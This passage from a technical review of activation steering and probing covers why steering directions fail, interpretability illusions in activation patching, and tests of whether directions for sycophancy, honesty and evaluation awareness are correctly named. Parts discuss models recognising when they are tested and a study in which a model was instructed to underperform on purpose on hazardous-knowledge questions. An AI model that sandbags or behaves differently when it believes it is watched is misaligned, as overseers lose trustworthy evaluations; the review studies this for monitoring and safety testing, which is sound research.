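Another explanation is that the probe may have learned to recognise the results of a mistake, such as muddled reasoning. Altering those results in the activations wouldn't repair the reasoning that produced them. The timing of the signal suggests this, because the probe was only 54.4% accurate at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything (chance is 50%). Liu also steered with directions taken from the end of the prompt, but the gains of 0.2 to 1.6 points were too small to distinguish from zero.

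A small neural network trained to edit activations raised accuracy by 2.8 points. It corrected 140 answers and made 104 correct ones wrong. Because 2.8 is close to 1.6, this is weak evidence that nonlinear edits succeed where fixed directions fail. Even without steering, a correctness probe was useful for choosing which questions to answer. When Liu kept only the 60% of test questions that the probe scored highest, accuracy was 5.5 points above the overall rate.

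### Three factors behind a direction's effect

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, derive a formula for why a push fails. They measure a concept by the total probability of the next tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Let pᵢ be the probability of token i, and let rᵢ be 1 if the token expresses the concept and 0 otherwise. A small push v changes the logits by u = Jv, where J is the Jacobian. The probability of token i then changes by approximately

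pᵢ(uᵢ − ū), where ū = Σ pⱼuⱼ,

because a token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average. Summing over the concept's tokens gives

Σ rᵢpᵢ(uᵢ − ū) = Cov(r, u) = σ(u) × σ(r) × Corr(r, u),

where the covariance, standard deviations and correlation all weight each token by its probability.

The first factor, σ(u), is the capacity, which measures how much the push changes the output overall. The second, σ(r), is the responsiveness, which equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the concept's total probability in that context. The responsiveness is near zero when the concept is almost impossible or almost certain. The third is the alignment, which is positive if the push favours the concept's tokens over others and negative if it favours the others.

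Suppose the next word has a 20% chance of being "sorry", a 40% chance of being "yes" and a 40% chance of being "the", and only "sorry" expresses the concept. The table shows the product of the factors for several pushes. The fourth row uses a different context, in which "sorry" is much less likely.

| Push | Logit changes (sorry, yes, the) | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Change in "sorry" per unit of push |
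|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 1, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Hardly reaches the output | 0.01, 0, 0 | 0.004 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.0016 |
| Moves other words | 0, 1, −1 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Favourable, but "sorry" starts at 0.1% | 1, 0, 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Favours a rival | 0, 1, 0 | 0.49 | 0.40 | −0.41 | −0.08 |

The push with the largest capacity has no effect on "sorry", because it only shifts probability between the other two words. It would still score high on a measure of overall disturbance, such as KL divergence. The factors also aren't fully independent. For a push that acts only on "sorry", capacity falls along with responsiveness when the word becomes rare.

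The case of the made-up countries looks like a failure of alignment. Galeone and colleagues found that the detection signal made words such as "fictional" less likely and "The", a common opening for an invented answer, more likely. They didn't measure the three factors, but a push that changes the logits this way would be negatively aligned with refusal.

### What the factors look like in four models

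Shafran and Geva measured the factors for 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They defined a concept's tokens as those that appeared in texts expressing the concept and never in neutral texts.

The capacity to affect the output was concentrated in few dimensions. Their effective number is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the output's sensitivities to each of a set of perpendicular directions. If 30 directions matter equally and the rest not at all, this gives 30. The median was 23.3 in Qwen, 24.8 in Gemma, 30.1 in Mistral and 47.2 in Llama, or roughly 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. The number rose from 8 to 13 in early layers to 37 to 97 in late ones, and the directions that most affected the output changed with the context.

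The other 99% of dimensions may still affect the output. Ten directions with a sensitivity of 1 and a thousand with a sensitivity of 0.01 would give a count of about 40, even though the thousand weak ones account for half of the total sensitivity. A direction with a small component in each of the weak ones could still influence the output.

Differences in means had 26% more capacity than linear probes and 90% more than random directions. This helps explain why differences in means steer better, but a 26% advantage seems too small to account for the whole gap in AxBench.

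Responsiveness limits how much steering can change the text before it becomes incoherent. As long as the output stayed reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens already ranked in the top 2.5%. Random directions showed the same pattern, so the limit comes mostly from the context. The limit is still fairly loose, because 2.5% of Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens is about 6,400 tokens.

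The best direction for a concept also depended on the context. For each context, Shafran and Geva calculated which direction of change in the activations would most favour the concept's tokens. For the same concept in two contexts, these directions were nearly perpendicular in early layers, and in most of the models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 even in late layers. Low cosine similarity alone is weak evidence, since very different directions can have similar effects. Shafran and Geva also tested each context's best direction in other contexts, where it kept less than 10% of the achievable alignment in early layers and at most 40% in later ones.

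A direction's effect also depends on the token where it is added. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", researchers added a "green" direction at one token at a time and measured the probability that the next word is "green". The last token had the highest capacity, but the direction's alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". Adding the direction at the earlier word had 3.2 times the effect of adding it at the last token.

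They then steered with differences in means on 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. The effect was 84% smaller when capacity was low than when it was high, and 95% smaller when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, adding a concept's own direction could suppress the concept. This pattern is guaranteed for a tiny push, because the effect equals the product of the three factors. In the experiment, the relation also held for pushes of practical size, and all three factors varied widely in ordinary text.

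Shafran and Geva's most practical result is the causal probe. For each concept, they found the 128 directions to which the output was most sensitive on average, then trained a linear probe that could use only those. Its median steering score was 118% higher than an ordinary probe's in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, which matters little for steering but more for monitoring, since the error rate rises from 6.2% to 9.6%. Causal probes often steered only about as well as differences in means, which are much simpler to compute.

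Scoring a concept by its tokens works much better for "green" than for honesty, which has no specific vocabulary. The formula can include later tokens by adding up the effects, but someone still has to list the words that count as honest. Context probably matters for orientations too. A direction that fails to make the model more honest on one set of prompts may succeed on others where a truthful answer was already fairly likely.

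### Control through an unused route

A direction can have all three factors in its favour and still play no part in the model's ordinary behaviour. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this for activation patching along a direction. This method runs the model on one input and replaces only the activation's projection on a unit vector v with its value from another input. If the output changes as it would with the other input, researchers often conclude that v carries the relevant information.

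Their example is a network with three neurons. It turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and computes its output as

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

Only the third neuron carries x to the output. The first also holds x but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

The activation is (1, 0, 1) when x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) when x = 5. Patching the third neuron's value from the second activation into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching either of the other neurons instead leaves the output at 1.

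Now suppose we patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two neurons. The projections of the two activations on v are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so the patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0). The activation becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network would give for an input of 5, although the third neuron, which it normally relies on, still holds 1. The patch uses the difference between the inputs in the first neuron to change the second, which is normally zero but affects the output.

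Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The reading along v also tracks x exactly, since it always equals x/√2. But if further training made the network stop writing x to the first neuron, the reading would fall to zero while the output remained x. A monitor built on v would then fail even though the network's behaviour had not changed.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed something to". The right answer is "Mary", and the model relies partly on which of the two names came first. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. DAS trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with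 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activity can't affect the output.

The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured as a difference in logits. A 100% reduction means the model has no preference on average.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
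| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of that direction read by the heads that copy the name | 127.5% | 63.1% |

As in the three-neuron example, the direction in the MLP lost most of its effect when Makelov and colleagues removed the part that doesn't affect the MLP's output. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with a stronger effect, so such directions can exist regardless of what an MLP has learned. They also used such directions to change factual answers, for example to make GPT2-XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome".

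They can't fully rule out that the MLP holds two useful signals that normally cancel, but they think this is unlikely because the same explanation would have to apply to nearly every MLP between two components exchanging information.

Their advice is to look for directions in the residual stream, where researchers already fit nearly all directions for orientations. At a given token, earlier layers can affect later ones only through the residual stream, and every direction in it could affect at least one of the later layers they checked. This makes the problem less likely, but Shafran and Geva's results suggest that it can still occur. If the output responds only weakly to most dimensions in a given context, a direction can detect an orientation mostly through those weak dimensions, while most of its control comes from a few strong ones.

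### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these directions illusions. Inputs naturally make activations vary along some dimensions that the next component ignores, so even a good description of that variation will include an ignored part. They see such directions as facts about how the network represents information.

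They also argue that the test for illusions would wrongly reject the third neuron in the three-neuron network. The network's output depends on activations along the direction (0, 2, 1). The third neuron's direction is (0, 0, 1), and its component along (0, 2, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only that component raises the output from 1 to 1.8, while patching with the full direction raises it to 5. Because the component has only 20% of the full effect, the test would classify the third neuron as an illusion too.

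This result depends on leaving the shortened vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its reduced length. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling to that length returns the output to 5. Rescaling therefore restores the third neuron's full effect in this network, although Wu and colleagues suggest it would make the neuron look worse. It also restores the full effect of the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the third neuron does. The test can't identify the right direction in this example either way, because the network has only one output and therefore reads only one direction. The test is more informative for GPT-2's MLP, which writes to 768 dimensions.

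Their other main objection is that the GPT-2 effect is too small. The model gets 91.6% of these sentences right, but the patch in the MLP switched at most 4.2% of the answers. In their own work on other tasks, successful patches often produce the intended answer about 85% of the time, so they consider 4.2% a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components contribute to the same signal, and that one component responsible for nearly half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

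The disagreement is partly about words. Both sides accept that patching along a direction can produce a behaviour through a combination of activity that doesn't occur in normal runs. Atticus Geiger co-authored both the reply and the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

### When a part does more than the whole

In the GPT-2 results, patching one direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, but patching the whole residual stream reduced it by only 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* how a part can have a larger effect than the whole.

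Let Δ be the difference between the two activations and w the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. For small changes, replacing the whole activation changes the output by w·Δ, while patching along a unit vector d changes it by (w·d)(d·Δ). Over any full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w·Δ. Patching along one direction can therefore have a larger effect than replacing the whole activation only if the combined effect of the other directions is in the opposite direction.

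Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Replacing the whole activation has an effect of 1. The best single direction lies halfway between Δ and w, at 22.5 degrees from each, and has an effect of 1.207. It has a larger effect because it also moves the activation by 0.354 along the second axis, where the two inputs don't differ. The direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207. If w is (0, 1) instead, replacing the whole activation has no effect, but the new best direction has an effect of 0.5.

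In general, patching along one direction can raise the output by at most ½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖). In the three-neuron network, Δ is (4, 0, 4) and w is (0, 2, 1), so replacing the whole activation raises the output by 4, while patching along the most effective direction raises it by 8.3. A search for the strongest effect would therefore choose a direction that makes the network output 9.3 when the patched-in input was 5.

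Training with DAS tends to select such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters on tasks such as subject-verb agreement and the sentiment of film reviews. They first patched the last activation before the output, where replacing the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the input. DAS directions trained in the usual way, to make the new answer likely, exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times that of changing the input. When they changed only the training objective, so that it rewarded matching the effect of changing the input, the directions typically came within 3% of that effect. This is strong evidence that the excess comes from the objective.

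The same excess appeared at earlier layers in the six smallest models, at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, the trained direction changed the output even though replacing the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or in combination with one other part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the input. Much of the excess came from attention. Holding attention weights at their original values removed 58% of the total excess, while whole-activation patching kept 90% of its total effect. The trained directions evidently made later tokens attend to positions that would otherwise have received little attention.

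Difference-in-means directions, which are found without searching for a large effect, mostly had effects close to that of patching the whole activation. This is another reason to prefer them for learning what the model does on its own.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of replacing the whole activation alongside the effect of any learned direction. If the direction has a larger effect, the excess shouldn't count as extra evidence that the model uses it. If only the direction has an effect, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses that location. But a direction can pass this check and still be wrong, as in the three-neuron network, where the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole activation. A direction can also have a larger effect than the whole activation and still be largely right, as Makelov and colleagues argue for theirs in GPT-2's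 residual stream. The check only compares the sizes of effects, so showing how a direction produces its effect requires separate evidence.

All these tasks have a single correct next word, but researchers could adapt the comparison to orientations. They could take two prompts about the same fact, one that leads the model to lie and one that doesn't, and replace the whole activation in the lying run with the one from the honest run at matching tokens. If this makes a true answer 10 percentage points more likely, while steering with an "honesty" direction makes it 40 points more likely, at least 30 of those 40 points come from a change that doesn't occur at that location in the model's own honest runs. The prompts would have to match closely, because replacing the whole activation also transfers every other difference between them.

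## Testing whether the direction deserves its name

A direction can pass all the controls described so far and still have the wrong name. Xu and Sun's vectors for Kantian and utilitarian ethics moved responses towards both frameworks alike. Xu and Sun then recorded how activations changed when a prompt asked for an ethical framework without naming one, and when it contained only a filler paragraph. The component the two vectors shared was closer to the change caused by the generic request than to the change caused by the filler, and vectors for three other ethical theories also contained it. This suggests that "apply an ethical framework" describes these vectors better than "Kantian" does.

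A direction can also be misnamed because of a confound in the examples. One of the "formality" pairs that Venkatesh and Kurapath used contrasts drafting a professional email with texting a friend, and one "truthfulness" pair contrasts an accurate summary of an event with made-up details. Vectors built from such pairs could just as well represent emails or non-fiction.

### What a name claims

Joshi and colleagues use computer scientist Judea Pearl's scheme to sort claims about a model's internals into associations, interventions and counterfactuals, with refusal as their example. If activations at some layer predict which prompts the model will refuse, there is an association between those activations and refusal. If replacing those activations changes the refusal rate, the intervention works on the tested prompts, but this doesn't show that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism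 or that the change will hold up against new jailbreaks. A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as which change would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak that succeeded.

Steering is an intervention. It shows that

p(y | do(h := h + αv)),

the probability of output y when a researcher sets the activation to h + αv, varies with the strength α. The stronger claim from the start of the report, that v is a variable in the model's own computation, doesn't follow, because the vector may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't normally take.

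Besides specificity and transfer to other data, Joshi and colleagues would ideally like changes to the direction to combine correctly with changes to the rest of the computation. To test an honesty direction, one could change the model's stored answer to a question from "Paris" to "Rome". The model should then say "Rome" when the honesty variable is set to honest, and anything else, including "Paris", when it is set to dishonest. A vector that only makes "Paris" more likely would fail this test.

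Joshi and colleagues attribute to Nanda and colleagues the objection that interpretability should be judged by results on well-chosen test tasks, whatever the internal variables turn out to be. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task matters elsewhere only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the test but fail in use. This matters most for a safety monitor, because people rely on its name to predict what it will do in untested situations.

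For some directions, even the usual steering check provides little evidence that the name is right. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered reasoning models with vectors for mathematical concepts. In R1-Qwen-7B, steering moved the internal reading of the concept in the expected direction for 36 of 53 concepts, but the concept's name appeared at most 0.01 times per 100 words, with or without steering. The paper describes steering as "at best a weak validation" of these vectors.

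If two names for a direction predict the same result on a set of prompts, repeating the experiment on those prompts can't distinguish between them. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Distinguishing between the names likewise requires prompts on which they predict different results.

### Rival names for a sycophancy direction

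Suppose that adding a direction makes a model accept more of its users' false claims. The researcher calls the direction "sycophancy", meaning that the model gives way to the user's view even though it could otherwise answer correctly. The direction could instead represent agreement in general, politeness, low confidence or avoidance of conflict. The results in the table are illustrative predictions, not data. They are for questions that the model answers correctly when the user gives no opinion.

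| Name | User is right (direction subtracted) | User is wrong but invites correction (direction added) | No user opinion (direction added) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Still agrees | Accepts the false claim | No change |
| Agreement | Disputes the correct claim | Accepts the false claim | No change |
| Politeness | Agrees more bluntly | Corrects the user more courteously | More courteous answer |
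| Low confidence | Agrees more firmly | Corrects hesitantly or gives way | More hedging |
| Avoidance of conflict | Still agrees | Corrects the user | No change |

When the user is right, the researcher has to subtract the direction, because the unsteered model already agrees and adding the direction could hardly increase agreement. The test needs both this condition and the one where the user invites correction, because agreement differs from sycophancy only in the first and avoidance of conflict differs from it only in the second. A real direction may also be a mixture of these traits, which would produce a blend of these results.

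The predictions depend on the definition. Someone who defines sycophancy as telling users what they want to hear would expect a sycophantic model to correct users who ask to be corrected. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) cites a finding that experts consistently count unwarranted praise as sycophantic but disagree about many other behaviours. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) treats sycophancy as several combinations of personality traits and makes predictions for each. For example, adding a mix of high flexibility, high sentimentality and low inquisitiveness should most increase agreement with emotionally charged statements.

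The closest real experiment is by Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They used arithmetic problems and simple factual questions that the model could demonstrably answer correctly, and varied whether the user's claim was correct and whether the response praised the user. They then computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the two agreement directions had a cosine of about 0.99 in early layers but only 0.07 by layer 25. Averaged over layers, steering towards sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points, while the most affected other behaviour changed by 1.0. Steering against genuine agreement changed its rate by 8.7 points, while the most affected other behaviour changed by 0.4.

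A general agreement direction would produce the same steering result, so the result isn't clear evidence of separate behaviours. Before steering, the model accepted nearly every correct claim and almost no false ones. Adding general agreement would mainly raise its acceptance of false claims, and subtracting it would mainly lower its acceptance of correct ones. Each change would therefore appear to affect only one kind of agreement.

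A harder test used common misconceptions, such as that there is a secret military base under Denver airport. The model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its unsteered responses, which left more room for change. Steering towards sycophantic agreement changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as the most affected other behaviour, and the ratio for genuine agreement was 2.9. This is better evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separable, though the separation is less clean.

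The sycophantic-agreement direction may also partly represent saying false things, since sycophantic agreement produces a false answer and genuine agreement a true one. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave its relation to honesty open. Their grid always includes a user's claim, so it would be useful to add the condition with no user opinion, where a falsehood direction would still produce wrong answers.

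Earlier "sycophancy" vectors worked without these distinctions because a difference in means computed from mixed examples overlaps with each component. Adding such a vector can increase agreement and praise together, so its success is not evidence that sycophancy is a single variable.

### State or output

If a direction represents a variable, later layers should use an edited value as they would use the original. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* first demonstrates this in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state is a bit that depends on the order of the moves. The researchers flipped this bit in the activation at the token where the model had written it, without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the flipped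 bit in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same rank. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit wasn't simply pushing the model towards one answer.

They then steered the first version of the task with a function vector, which Todd and colleagues introduced. It produced the intended next state in 64% of cases. But only 6–13% of the vector's squared length lay in the subspace where they had edited the bit, so a very different change to the activations produced similar behaviour.

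The remapped-label test used ordinary word tasks, such as translation, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt assigns the correct answer to label 0 in one version and to label 1 in the other. Let g₀ and g₁ be the changes that steering makes to the model's preference for label 0 over label 1 in these two versions. The researchers split them into

S = (g₀ − g₁)/2 and T = (g₀ + g₁)/2.

A vector that represents "give the correct answer" should favour label 0 in one version and label 1 in the other. For example, if g₀ = 1 and g₁ = −1, then S = 1 and T = 0. A vector that only promotes label 0 has the same effect in both versions, so g₀ = g₁ = 1, which gives S = 0 and T = 1.

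Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels in 93.3% of pairs and Llama in 70.3%. The steering effect didn't reverse when the label assignment was reversed. S, the part of the effect that followed the assignment, was −0.32 in Qwen and −0.25 in Llama, so it pushed slightly towards the wrong label in both models. T was −1.09 in Qwen and 0.23 in Llama. In Qwen, steering promoted label 1 on average in both versions.

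This rules out an abstract "correct answer" signal, but not every kind of task state. A vector could put the model into a state of translating into Spanish without helping it choose between arbitrary labels. Two further results make a natural task state less likely. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between activations with and without a demonstrated task, and shortening them to that length removed nearly all of their effect. Adding each vector at its usual layer and subtracting it at a later one also removed the task-specific effect, unless the subtraction came late in the network, so the layers in between hadn't turned the added vector into a lasting state of their own.

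The remapping method applies to orientations more readily than these numbers do. For sycophancy, a researcher could keep the question the same and switch the user's opinion between options A and B. A direction for deferring to the user should favour whichever option the user favours, giving a large S and a small T. A vector that promotes the letter A would give a small S and a large T. For honesty, the researcher could swap the meanings of the answer letters, as Jayabahu did when testing probes.

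The negative result may not apply to orientation vectors. Researchers found it using vectors added at one token to trigger a specific task, while orientation vectors often act throughout a response and can work even when they are only a few per cent as long as a typical activation. Orientations also lack an exact rule for what should happen next, so the flipped-bit test has no direct equivalent for open-ended text.

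### Is evaluation awareness one thing?

Developers would like to suppress evaluation awareness during a safety test to see how a model behaves in real use, so it matters whether a direction with that name is labelled correctly. Xu and Sun warn that the effect of such a direction may come from something it shares with related dispositions. If suppressing it also reduces caution, for example, developers will test a less cautious model than the one people use.

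*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* measured evaluation awareness in six ways across 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The measures included how well models sort transcripts into tests and real use, how well they do so when layout is no longer a clue, how well the distinction can be read from their activations, and how much the framing of a harmful request changes their response. If these all measured one ability, models that did well on one should generally do well on the others.

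Only one of the 15 correlations between measures was statistically significant. Models that sorted transcripts better were less swayed by the framing of harmful requests (rank correlation −0.79), and this held after controlling for model size. How well models sorted transcripts was not significantly correlated with the layout-controlled score (−0.18) or with how readable the distinction was (−0.11).

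With 32 to 36 models in each comparison, true correlations above about 0.25 are unlikely for those last two pairs. But noisy measures also produce low correlations. The best model on the layout-controlled test had an AUROC of only 0.622, so many of the differences between models on that test may be noise. The study shows that the six scores aren't interchangeable, but it is weaker evidence that models have several distinct abilities.

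Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along an evaluation direction at three layers also changed its behaviour on three tasks, while random vectors had no such effects. On one task, the steered model labelled every deployment prompt "evaluation", but steering could have made that answer more likely without changing whether the model represents the prompt as an evaluation.

Steering's effect on harmful requests doesn't fit the name "evaluation" well. Steering towards "evaluation" made these requests succeed about 7.5 points more often, but when the researchers told 35 models that a grader would assess the response, compliance fell by 4.8 points on average. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in some models, including by 30 points in Qwen2-7B. The direction may therefore represent "this isn't real" more than "someone is checking". This is only a guess, since an average over 35 models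 may not describe this Llama model. Comparing the vector with one built the same way for hypothetical situations would test this guess.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared what probes detect, what models write and what steering changes in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, with wording such as "You are talking to a real user" in one prompt of each pair and "You are talking to an AI evaluator" in the other. At each model's best layer, the direction separated real user requests from an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7, but the two sets also differ in topic and style, much like the prompts in Devbunova's study.

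The models rarely mentioned being tested. GPT-5.4 scored their responses to 1,000 benchmark prompts from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to the test), and at least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0. The probe's reading hardly predicted which prompts would produce a mention, with rank correlations below 0.19 at every layer.

That ceiling of 0.19 is less low than it seems, because rare mentions limit the possible correlation. If a share p of responses mention a test, even a perfect probe can reach a correlation of only √(3p(1 − p)). This is 0.41 for the model that mentioned tests most often (6.1%) and 0.07 for the one that mentioned them least (0.17%). The comparison with random directions is more telling. In four of the six models, the best of ten sets of random directions reached a higher peak correlation than the probe, although using the best of ten makes the comparison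 strict.

Steering towards evaluation raised the average score by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B the effect was irregular, and many settings produced empty responses. Heidari and colleagues didn't steer the two remaining models. They conclude that reading, mentioning and steering are distinct aspects of evaluation awareness. The steering result also fits a narrower name, "talk about evaluators", because the prompts used to find the direction mention evaluators and the judge's score is based on such mentions. A better experiment would measure whether steering changes a choice that should depend on whether the model is being tested, using only responses that never mention a test.

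In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to do badly on purpose on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then steered the model to see how much of the lost accuracy would return. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.816 for recognising evaluations, but steering along the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the loss. The best sparse-autoencoder feature recovered 25%, and a feature labelled as Japanese emoticons recovered up to 21.8%.

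The emoticon result suggests that the label has little to do with the effect. The questions have four options, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy, which would recover (25 − 15.6)/(58.6 − 15.6) = 21.9% of the lost accuracy. Steering with emoticons may only have stopped the model from deliberately picking wrong answers. The best feature raised accuracy to only about 26%, so its effect could have the same explanation. By contrast, adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the model was in deployment recovered 83% of the lost accuracy.

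### When one model writes the definition and the rubric

In many studies of traits, a language model writes the trait's definition, the contrasting prompts and the grading rubric, and a language model also grades the responses. A mistake in the definition can then pass through every step unnoticed. Suppose the definition of sycophancy mixes agreement with praise. The prompts will elicit both, the direction may mostly represent praise, and the rubric will count praise as sycophancy. Steering will then raise the sycophancy score even if the model agrees with no more false claims than before.

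A judge may also favour text from related models. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes judges giving inflated scores to models trained on data from a model related to the judge. Zeng and colleagues studied 53 traits in two models, one of which, gpt-oss-20b, was also the judge. To check whether grading its own text biased the scores, they had it and GPT-4.1-mini score steered responses from a third model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on three traits. The two judges' scores followed similar trends as steering got stronger. This makes bias towards its own text less of a concern, although both judges could still share a bad definition of a trait.

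Feng and colleagues call this problem "evaluation circularity". They compared their judge's scores with those of three human experts and found an average correlation of 0.91. A judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did about as well. Other checks against humans were easier to pass because they used pairs of responses with very different scores. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, the judge had scored one response in each pair below 20 and the other above 70. For "evil", one person agreed with the judge on 28 of 30 pairs and another on 29. Izawa and colleagues paired responses scoring above 80 with responses scoring 10 to 30. Agreement on such extreme pairs is weak evidence that a rise from 40 to 55 is real.

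The human check by Geng and colleagues was harder, because it included unclear cases and the annotators were not told the judge's score or which trait the prompt had requested. The annotators saw one of the two opposite traits clearly expressed in 79% of the responses. The judge's filter kept 82% of the responses in which they saw the requested trait.

Agreement with human raters shows that the judge applies the definition as people would. This isn't guaranteed, as Luo and colleagues found when their judge failed its calibration. Agreement can't show that the definition covers only one orientation, because people using a definition that mixes several will also score the mixture highly. Vennemeyer and colleagues avoid much of this problem by checking whether the model's answer matches the user's claim and measuring praise separately. Where no such direct check exists, a researcher can write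 a separate rubric for each rival name and score every response on all of them, as Xu and Sun did for the two ethical frameworks. If a "sycophancy" vector raises the politeness score as much as the sycophancy score, the name is in doubt even when the judge is accurate.
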